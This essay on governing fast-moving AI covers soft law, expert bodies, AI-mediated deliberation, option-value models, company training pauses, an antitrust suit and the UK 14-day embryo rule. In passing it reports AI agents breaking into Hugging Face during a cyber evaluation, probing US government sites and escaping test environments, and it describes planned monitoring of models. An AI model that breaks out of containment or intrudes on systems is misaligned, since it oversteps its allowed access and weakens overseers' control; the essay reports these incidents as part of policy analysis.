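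The limit also applies only to institutions that react to what they have already seen. Kunisch and Rodrigues compensate for the delay by basing the response on a prediction of where the system will be when the response takes effect. Legislators can similarly set rules in advance that apply once models reach a particular level of ability. Kalman's think tank would also work from predictions.

But predictions about exponential growth can go badly wrong. If legislators planned 40 months ahead assuming a doubling every seven months, and it actually doubled every four, they would underestimate the final level by a factor of about twenty. An institution that relies on forecasts therefore needs to update them often.

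### Soft law and standing experts

Many people who accept that legislatures are too slow want other bodies to act first. One option is soft law, which means standards, codes and guidelines that carry weight but that courts cannot directly enforce. Gary Marchant, who helped set out the pacing problem, defends soft law in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Soft law can apply across national borders, and it is easier to experiment with than legislation because people can abandon whatever fails. Marchant recalls that some participants in discussions about nanotechnology fifteen years earlier insisted that only binding law was acceptable, but in 2021 the United States still had no law specifically about nanotechnology.

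The main weakness of soft law is that companies can often ignore it. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and compared them on more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised, so outsiders would have had trouble finding out whether companies kept those promises.

Marchant's best example of soft law that works comes from stem cell research, which the top academic journals publish only if the scientists show that they followed agreed standards. Scientists need to publish, so the journals have power over them. It is hard to think of an equivalent for AI companies, which can release a model without approval from a journal or any similar body.

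Insurers can also pressure companies by refusing to cover those that ignore a guideline, and courts can hold companies liable for damage caused by ignoring well-established principles. Such principles would help the judges in Dickinson's account, who need a way to decide what counts as reasonable care. Companies may follow guidelines to discourage governments from passing stricter laws. But all of this pressure depends on slower institutions. Insurers care about guidelines partly because courts may award damages, and the threat of legislation works only if companies believe a legislature might act.

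Marchant admits that AI is a difficult case. Companies have good reason to follow a technical standard that lets their products work together, but much less reason to follow a guideline that reduces their profits, such as one against manipulating users.

Expert bodies with legal powers would be harder to ignore. In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, suggests that elected representatives set broad limits and let standing groups of experts make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit and review. Enow was responding to a January 2026 Pentagon directive to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release.

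Experts could plausibly decide within weeks whether a model had passed a safety test. But whether the public should accept the remaining risk is a political question that expertise does not settle. Letting experts decide it anyway would be faster but somewhat less legitimate, and sending it back to the legislature would restore much of the delay.

An expert body also needs staff and money. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts over two rounds in 2024 for *Governing rapid technological change*. The experts agreed that the durability of AI regulation would depend more on how well authorities implement and enforce it than on its scope or technical details. The group was small, and only three of the 41 responses came from industry, but the survey suggests that giving experts formal authority would achieve little without the resources to use it. The experts also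 wanted more citizen participation in AI governance but thought it less likely to happen.

### AI-assisted deliberation

Some researchers hope that AI itself could make participation easier by helping large groups deliberate more quickly. The best-known experiment used a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who developed a theory of public reasoning. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

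The participants, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, discussed social and political issues in small groups. Each person first wrote an opinion. One language model then drafted statements that the group might agree on, and another predicted how strongly the members would endorse each draft. The participants criticised the resulting statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it. Human mediators also wrote statements for comparison.

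Participants preferred the AI's statements 56% of the time (50% would have meant no preference) and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Tessler and colleagues reported that groups were less divided after the AI mediation, but not after merely sharing opinions. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* notes that the results also held in a citizens' assembly whose members reflected the country's demographics.

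A preference of 56% is a modest advantage, but the AI would be useful even if it were only as good as a skilled human mediator, because it can work with thousands of groups at once and a person can work with only a few. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) quotes the original paper as saying that the main opportunity is deliberation that is "time-efficient, fair, and scalable".

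The evidence on fairness to minorities is mixed. At first, the system weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. After it processed the criticisms, it tended to give minority views too much weight. This may be welcome in a discussion, where small groups are easily ignored, but it would be harder to defend if the statement became law.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may undermine deliberation, and that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around consensus. People may agree on a statement because it leaves out the points that divide them. A legislature usually has to settle those points, such as who will pay for a safety test and who may block a release.

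Other research suggests that some people would not take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of this research, describes a later study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study did not show participants what such a system produces, so good results might change some minds. But if sceptics stay away, a consensus on AI policy would not include the people most likely to object.

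AI mediation also leaves much of the work to humans. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper explores delegating deliberation to AI representatives, which could remove most of this work but might also remove much of the benefit. People in the original experiment often changed their views during the discussion, whereas people whose AI representatives reach an agreement overnight have not been persuaded of anything.

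Besides drafting acceptable statements, legislators spend time bargaining over money, consulting constituents and waiting for a majority. The British participants had none of these other tasks, and their conclusions did not bind anyone. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how much time AI would save in passing a law.

### Rav Dicta

AI can already help rabbis find relevant texts, which may shorten part of their work. In 2024 Koppel described in Mosaic a prototype at his lab, DICTA, that was meant to do this. The system searches a large library of Jewish texts and gives the relevant passages to a language model, which makes the model less likely to invent a source. Someone who asks about making instant oatmeal on the Sabbath will probably use the word "oatmeal", but the useful sources discuss *gibul*, the technical term for mixing or kneading. The system therefore has to identify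 the legal principle, turn it into search terms, and then look in the books most likely to be authoritative.

The following year, according to NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026), representatives of the Hasidic movement Chabad suggested that Koppel build a specialised chatbot. The result was Rav Dicta ("rav" means rabbi), which answers questions from rabbinic literature. Koppel says it is mainly for study and should not replace a living rabbi.

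This fits his concern that people who consult a machine for rulings skip the arguments that train their judgement. A rabbi can save time by using Rav Dicta to find twenty relevant responsa and then reading them. The habit of copying its answer without reading the arguments would do the most damage with new technologies, where quick rulings seem most useful.

Other rabbis make a similar distinction. Amar (2026), in *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch*, reports that Rabbi Aharon Harel uses AI almost daily but warns against treating it as a halakhic authority. This distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, because a chatbot's explanation of the sources, if it is good enough for study, will often include the answer.

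## The view that the technology should wait for deliberation

Kalman, Marchant and Enow want to close the gap between technology and rules by making institutions faster. AI companies could also close it by building and releasing models more slowly. People who favour this regard the speed of AI as a choice, because companies decide when to train and release models, and governments decide whether to let them. If a society needs three years to work out what it wants from a technology, then on this view the technology should wait.

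Poggiali (2025), in *Solidarity, Not Speed, for AI Governance*, makes a democratic case for waiting. Poggiali advises the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the commentary without taking a position. Kalman took the failure to govern social media as a reason to hurry, but Poggiali sees it as a reason to deliberate properly. Poggiali argues that powerful people use speed to avoid accountability, while "strategic slowness" leaves time to consult everyone else.

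One of Poggiali's examples is dWallet, a digital wallet that the Brazilian government and a Silicon Valley company launched in April 2025 to let people sell their personal data. Brazil had made data protection a constitutional right only three years earlier. When dWallet launched, the Brazilian Congress was still considering a bill to rebuild the law around such sales and had not yet decided whether it wanted a market in personal data.

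Poggiali's model for doing better is the World Wide Web Consortium, which brought companies and engineers together to agree on open standards for the early web. Its deliberation helped to keep the web open, but browser makers did not wait for it. In the 1990s Netscape and Microsoft kept adding features of their own, and the consortium standardised some of them afterwards.

### Amistics

The novelist Neal Stephenson coined the word "Amistics" in *Seveneves* (2015) for the choices a culture makes about which technologies to adopt. He named it after the Amish, who weigh new devices against their Ordnung, the rules of their community. In the novel, every culture makes such choices, usually without noticing. Brian Boyd applied the idea to AI in "Why We Need Amistics for AI," published in *The New Atlantis* in 2024.

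Boyd thinks Americans debate technology in the wrong order. They let it develop and then write an "ethics of" whatever has arrived. Boyd would have a community first decide what kind of life it wants to protect, then choose the kinds of AI that serve that life and give up the rest. For example, a university that asks how students should use chatbots for essay feedback has already accepted the chatbots. If it first decided that students should learn to discuss their writing with another person, it might keep its writing centre and allow chatbots only for checking grammar.

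This requires a group whose members agree on what they want, and Boyd doubts that humanity as a whole is such a group. The Meaning Alignment Institute, with funding from OpenAI, had a chatbot interview about 500 people to find the values behind their moral opinions. Participants then voted on which value was wiser in a particular situation. Boyd admires the work but borrows an objection from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who wrote that power lies with whoever decides which options people can choose from. For example, if a boy hates his medication and is bored at school, a friend might tell the boy's father to take him out of the school. Boyd doubts that OpenAI would let ChatGPT give that advice, given the headlines that might follow.

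Boyd admits that amistics works poorly where people have no shared purpose, and cites OpenAI's decisions about ChatGPT, federal policy and even a public school district as examples. Boyd also wants a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but can only suggest that readers press their representatives for partial limits. Amistics is therefore mostly a theory of how communities can control the use of technology.

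Even a united community may not keep up with new technology. The historian Dixie Dillon Lane raises this problem in Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country*, a response to Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI. Lane finds it hard enough to manage a smartphone, and sees no way to judge every new form of AI with so little information. Lane proposes deciding on whole categories before individual products. Once the Amish had refused to own cars, they could take their time deciding when to ride in one. A school could likewise decide whether generative AI belongs in the classroom at all, and argue about exceptions later.

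Such a default removes much of the time pressure, because nobody has to revise it whenever a company releases a model. But it also keeps out good tools until somebody argues for them, and it is hard to apply when companies build AI into the word processor a school already uses. Koppel's rabbis take the opposite approach, ruling on one device at a time and letting general principles emerge.

### What waiting is worth

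Economists have a more precise argument for delay, based on option value, which is what people gain by putting off an irreversible choice until they know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in 1974 for the development of natural land. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it next year, but once it floods the valley, it cannot undo the flooding.

Suppose a tool yields 10 in each of two periods but has a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss, and nobody knows whether it is dangerous until the second period. If the loss is 50, a society that adopts the tool now gets 10 in the first period, then has a 90% chance of another 10 and a 10% chance of losing 50. Adopting now is therefore worth 10 + 9 − 5 = 14. This is better than waiting, which gives up the first 10 and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the society then adopts the tool only if it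 is safe.

If the loss is 200, adopting now is worth 10 + 9 − 20 = −1, and waiting is still worth 9. The two choices are worth the same when the loss is 100.

| Choice | Loss of 50 | Loss of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 14 | −1 |
| Wait, learn whether the tool is safe, then decide | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then adopt anyway | 4 | −11 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worthwhile only because the society learns something in the meantime. If it learns nothing by the second period, it has lost a period's benefits and gained nothing. In that case, it should never adopt the tool if the loss is 200, and should adopt it at the start if the loss is 50.

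The example also assumes that people can discover the danger without using the tool. If they can't, they will learn nothing by waiting, and a small trial may be the best choice. Suppose a tenth of the population tries the tool first, and that this is enough to show whether it is safe. With the larger loss, the trial is worth 1 + 9 − 2 = 8, nearly as much as waiting for free information.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, apply the same reasoning to governments facing the Collingridge dilemma. They want governments to start building the capacity to govern AI while it is still unclear how transformative AI will be. This preserves the option of intervening later without requiring anyone to stop developing AI today.

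### A model of gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, the sectors that have switched suffer damage, and some cannot switch back. Their suggested example is secondary schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harm students.

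At the start nobody knows whether there will be a disaster. Let μ be the probability that there will be one, and λ the rate at which it arrives if so. As long as nothing happens, people become more optimistic:

μ′(t) = −λ·μ(t)·(1 − μ(t))

In the paper's numerical example, the probability that the technology will eventually cause a disaster starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. One year without a disaster lowers the probability only to about 19%, and twenty such years lower it to about 8%. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology first in the least dangerous sectors and speed up adoption once a disaster looks unlikely.

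In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the future is discounted at 4%. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Under the paper's formula, the first sector would switch to the faster-improving technology after about nine years, and half of the sectors would have switched only after about 48.

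Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume the damage grows with the technology's abilities, as it would if a more fluent model wrote more persuasive disinformation. Discounted at 4%, a permanent harm that grows by 2.6% a year adds up to about 71 times its first-year amount, and one that grows by 3.8% adds up to 500 times its first-year amount. Most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so missing the first few years matters less.

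The result depends heavily on growth being so close to the discount rate. It reverses if the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, and faster improvement is then a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman say their parameter values are hugely uncertain, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations and not forecasts.

They also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast however few sectors use the technology, which favours waiting. If early use teaches people how to use the technology safely, they write, there may be a case for experimenting in a few sectors. In a working paper, the economist Joshua Gans finds that liability after the fact often works better than restrictions in advance. This is closer to Dickinson's view, but liability still requires a harm that somebody can pay for.

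Unregulated companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a social media platform can profit from disinformation that harms democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but regulators would need to know a great deal about each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler alternative, which lets low-risk sectors choose freely and makes high-risk sectors wait until a set date.

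This also partly answers people who worry about the benefits lost through delay, because a translation service would not have to wait until AI was safe enough to run a power grid. The answer is weaker for medicine. The model adds up output for one representative household, so gains in forty years can make up for losses now, but a patient who dies while a treatment is delayed gets nothing from those gains.

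The model covers the use of a new technology, not its development. It assumes that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it, and that it harms only the sectors that adopt it. But AI systems can also do damage before their release, and in 2026 this led OpenAI to stop some of its training twice.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI also found early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability defined as "Critical" in its safety policy. On August 18, it announced its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

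For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Many other experiments with Astra stayed on hold until they met the new security standard. The largest planned training run also stayed on hold while researchers tested smaller ones. Of the new safeguards, monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

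Anthropic said in August that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might make a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic's models had also escaped from test environments. In response, the company froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

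OpenAI announced a second pause on September 25, five days after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and ended it on October 1. This pause was broader than the first. According to 北京商报, it covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by the newest models inside the company. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

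OpenAI resumed training after tightening security and cutting off internet access for its most advanced training runs, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. On September 28, during the pause, it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". By November, Epoch AI was already testing the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

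These events show that a leading company can stop on its own, at a real sacrifice, and start again. They are weaker evidence that a pause can make room for public deliberation. OpenAI decided when to stop, what counted as enough progress and when to resume, and it was waiting for technical improvements. The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, whereas US agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days just for public comments on a draft rule.

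OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the same day as the delay, proposed a stricter test, under which companies would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. This could force a company to justify its decision, but it would not give the public a say.

Supporters of waiting could reply that a company should resume only after an outside body has reached a decision. Biologists did something similar in the 1970s, when they postponed certain genetic experiments until a conference at Asilomar had agreed on safety rules. The outside body would need a definite question and a deadline, because otherwise opponents of the technology could extend the pause by prolonging the discussion.

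### Rivals and antitrust law

The most common objection is that rivals will not wait. Two companies may both prefer that both slow down, yet each may do better by racing, whatever the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading companies as in this position. OpenAI's pauses count against the claim that rivals will never wait, though they were short and customers could still use its products.

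Anthropic had made the same objection to stopping alone, but it supported a joint slowdown. In June 2026, it said that the world should have the option to slow or pause advanced AI so that "societal structures" and safety research could catch up, Philstar (2026) reports. It said companies in several countries, particularly the United States and China, would have to stop together under rules they could verify. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). They asked for the option to slow down, much as Winter and Bullock recommend, rather than an immediate halt.

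On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for an industry-wide slowdown. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals that day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google.

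*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes the plaintiffs' argument that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than competition would require are giving subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs object to a private agreement among competitors, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

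Safety may be a poor defence if such an agreement existed. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court held that competitors cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments should be made to Congress. The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, however, and an essay and a few public replies may not be enough, since companies that independently reach the same decision do not break the law.

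Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption or new legislation. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and argue for structuring safety talks differently. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, because the companies could use it to stifle competition. His worry is reasonable, since an agreement to delay dangerous models could also protect the companies from newer rivals.

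A law that bound every company would avoid the antitrust problem and relieve companies of the fear that domestic rivals would overtake them. Some members of Congress have proposed letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. Condon reports that Trump had just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, which is much less than an agreement to slow down.

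Rivals matter more the longer a pause lasts. A company with a six-month lead loses about a thirteenth of it by stopping for two weeks, and may think the extra security justifies the delay. A three-year public deliberation would last six times as long as the lead itself. A company might accept a short pause on its own, but it would almost certainly need its rivals to stop too before accepting one long enough for a legislature to finish its work.

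## The view that slow bodies should set limits and leave daily decisions to faster ones

Some people want to divide the work so that a legislature has less to decide and needs a shorter pause, or none. A slow body, such as a parliament, would settle what a technology is for and what nobody may do with it. A faster body would then issue licences, take measurements and update the technical rules within those limits. Enow's standing groups of experts would work this way, and so do Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) rabbis who forbid unfiltered internet access but let filtering companies decide which sites to block.

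The arrangement makes sense if the answers to some questions change more slowly than the answers to others. Whether scientists may experiment on human embryos at all is a moral question, and a society's answer may last for decades. A laboratory's record-keeping can change when its manager leaves. A parliament is well placed to debate the morality of the research but poorly suited to inspecting laboratories.

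### Ways to divide the work

In delegated rule-making, a legislature states an aim and lets an agency write detailed rules with the force of law. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to limit common pollutants enough to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. Congress wrote that requirement in 1970, and the agency first set a limit for fine particles in 1997 and tightened it in 2006 and 2012 without a new statute. Carvão and colleagues trace such agencies' mixture of technical expertise and insulation from politics to the commission Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railways.

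How far an agency can stretch an old law depends on the courts. In 2024 the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, which leaves agencies less room to apply old laws to new technologies.

Licensing requires people to persuade the licensing body that their work is acceptable before they start, whereas under an ordinary ban officials have to discover a violation. The body can also attach conditions, send inspectors and withdraw the licence.

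A trigger rule is a rule agreed in advance that takes effect when a stated condition is met. American states must pay extra weeks of unemployment benefit once unemployment among insured workers passes a set level, so legislators don't have to pass an emergency law during a recession. Liu proposes similar triggers for robots, which would rely on regular reports of where firms use them. Triggers save time because people argue about the response before the emergency, but they depend on somebody measuring the right thing accurately.

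Legislatures can also plan to revisit their decisions. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, while a scheduled review only requires someone to look at the law again. Reviews are easier to neglect. The Environmental Protection Agency is supposed to review its air standards every five years, but has often missed the deadline, and campaigners have had to sue to get reviews finished.

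### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The UK has combined several of these tools for more than thirty years. In 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Scientists could now study living human embryos in the laboratory, and no British law dealt specifically with this research. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee of inquiry.

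The committee's sixteen members included doctors, lawyers and a theologian. They asked how people ought to treat an embryo, without trying to settle when it becomes a person. In 1984 a majority recommended allowing research for up to 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the body's future head-to-tail axis, appears at about that time. An embryo can split into twins until then, so one could argue that it is not yet a single individual.

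The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested a limit of 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form. Warnock wanted a definite number because anyone could check it, whereas scientists might argue about whether an embryo had reached a particular stage. Three members of the committee rejected all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research.

Parliament took another six years. In February 1985, MPs voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill by Enoch Powell that would have ended embryo research, but its opponents delayed it until it ran out of parliamentary time. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College set up a voluntary licensing body, which inspected clinics and applied the 14-day limit without any legal power. Scientists also had time to explain what the research was for, and by 1990 doctors were starting to test IVF embryos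 for inherited diseases. In April 1990, MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow research, which Parliament would quite possibly have banned if it had acted faster.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids anyone to keep a research embryo after the primitive streak appears. It treats the streak as having appeared no later than 14 days after egg and sperm are mixed, not counting time in a freezer. No licence can extend the limit, and breaking it can lead to ten years in prison.

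Parliament left the remaining decisions to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which began work in 1991. The authority decides whether a project needs human embryos and whether it serves a purpose that Parliament has approved, such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage. A research licence lasts for three years at most. Doctors and embryo researchers must be a minority of the authority's members, and none of them may be chair or deputy chair.

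This arrangement held up through several surprises. In 2001 Parliament used regulations to add research on serious disease to the approved purposes, which allowed scientists to study embryonic stem cells. Later that year a judge ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the Act, because its definition of an embryo assumed fertilisation. Parliament banned reproductive cloning less than three weeks later. The country's highest court decided in 2003 that the Act had covered cloned embryos all along. When Parliament revised the Act in 2008, it updated the definition and kept the 14-day limit.

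The limit also survived because for most of that time nobody could reach it. Embryos seldom lived much longer than a week in the laboratory until 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York kept some alive for 12 to 13 days. Both teams stopped because of the limit, although no US federal law required the New York team to do so. This is good evidence that the rule had become a norm among scientists. Compliance over the previous 25 years is much weaker evidence, since the limit had hardly restricted anyone's research.

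The 14-day limit on embryo research now restricts what scientists can study. Between the second and fourth weeks, the embryo lays down its basic body plan and starts to form organs, and many miscarriages and birth defects may begin then. Researchers can study later stages with tissue from terminated pregnancies, but they have very little from these two weeks. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and the UK fertility regulator backed the same change in late 2024. Opponents object that a limit does little to restrict research if it is extended as soon as scientists can reach it.

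Scientists can also make models of embryos from stem cells, without an egg or sperm. Limits counted in days do not work for these models because they can skip early stages. By 2023 some resembled a 14-day embryo, and Jacob Hanna's team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew one of these in about eight days. In 2024 British researchers adopted a voluntary code that forbids putting a model into a womb and requires scientists to justify, for each project, how long they will let a model grow.

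The legal limit for embryo research is still 14 days, and only Parliament can change it. The authority can say the limit is out of date but must keep enforcing it. This frustrates researchers, but people who distrust the research have accepted the system partly because the authority cannot loosen the limit by itself.

### Trigger rules inside AI companies

AI companies also use trigger rules, but they write the rules themselves. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In a typical framework, the company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, or the company cannot rule it out, the framework requires stronger safeguards.

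Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model that was far enough below the danger threshold, or a more capable one after installing the stronger safeguards and checking that they were sufficient. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic also planned to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and rival companies to act.

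In February 2026 Anthropic removed the strictest part of its safety policy. It had promised to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said it made no sense to keep such a promise alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will keep. But GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

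The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress, which the company may "observe or expect", also meets it.

A doubling here means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally gains a factor of three each year from more computing power and another three from better algorithms, for a total factor of nine. At double the pace, it would gain a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year. The baseline is the fastest progress the company has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI. The doubling counts only if automated research plausibly explains much of it and the trend seems likely to lead to further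 acceleration.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about where the company's research is heading, not about that one model.

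A good reason to let expectations count is that a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind that progress is finished, so a company that waits for the benchmark will act late. Anthropic admitted in its November 2 filing that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check an expectation. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. Zinner notes that the company's forecasts for future models were among the material it had stopped METR from publishing.

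Even past acceleration was hard to judge. In August, Anthropic had put it at less than a factor of two. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold by July 15. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in METR's later estimate. Nobody can date the doubling of Anthropic's research speed as confidently as an embryologist and an inspector can agree that an embryo is 15 days old.

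### What followed from meeting the threshold

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The policy commits the company to ambitious security research and to an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or by the models themselves. Anthropic also plans systematic tests of whether its models behave as their developers intend. The policy also recommends stricter measures, such as making a strong argument that not even the chief executive could misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. These recommendations are for the industry as a whole, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

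The clearest consequence is a requirement for outside review. If a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and the public version leaves out important information, at least one independent reviewer must receive a nearly complete version and may publish criticisms. But Anthropic based its decision on future models, so it is unclear whether this requirement applies to any model it has now. The company said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports.

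Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive announced two further measures. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. The measures may have been a response to the same acceleration, but he did not say that the threshold required them.

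Anthropic may start after waiting 14 days, so its rule shares little besides the number with the embryo limit, which requires embryologists to stop on day 14. Reuters, cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, observed that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the company's own.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the pledge hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total only 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which might be enough for a legislature to pass a narrow law. Both totals overstate the delay if researchers can keep making progress with the previous model while they wait.

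### Limits that measure the wrong thing

Institutions usually set limits on something easy to measure, hoping that it tracks what people care about. Parliament set its limit in days because they tracked an embryo's development, but that relationship doesn't hold for embryo models. Lawmakers have had a similar problem with limits on the computing power that companies use to train AI models.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26. Training compute is an attractive measure because a company knows it before release, and bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Small developers also avoid the paperwork, because their training runs fall well below these thresholds.

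But Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that companies apply after the initial training. One of these, inference-time scaling, lets a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps when it answers. It has produced particularly large gains in mathematics, programming and science.

A threshold based on training computation misses improvements that come from using more computation when the model runs, as a rough calculation shows. Training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns) and each token, or word fragment, of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly half the European threshold. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a short answer of 1,000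 tokens uses about 2 × 10^14 operations, and a million tokens of reasoning uses a thousand times as many. The extra reasoning may let the model solve much harder problems, but the model remains below the threshold because its training total stays the same.

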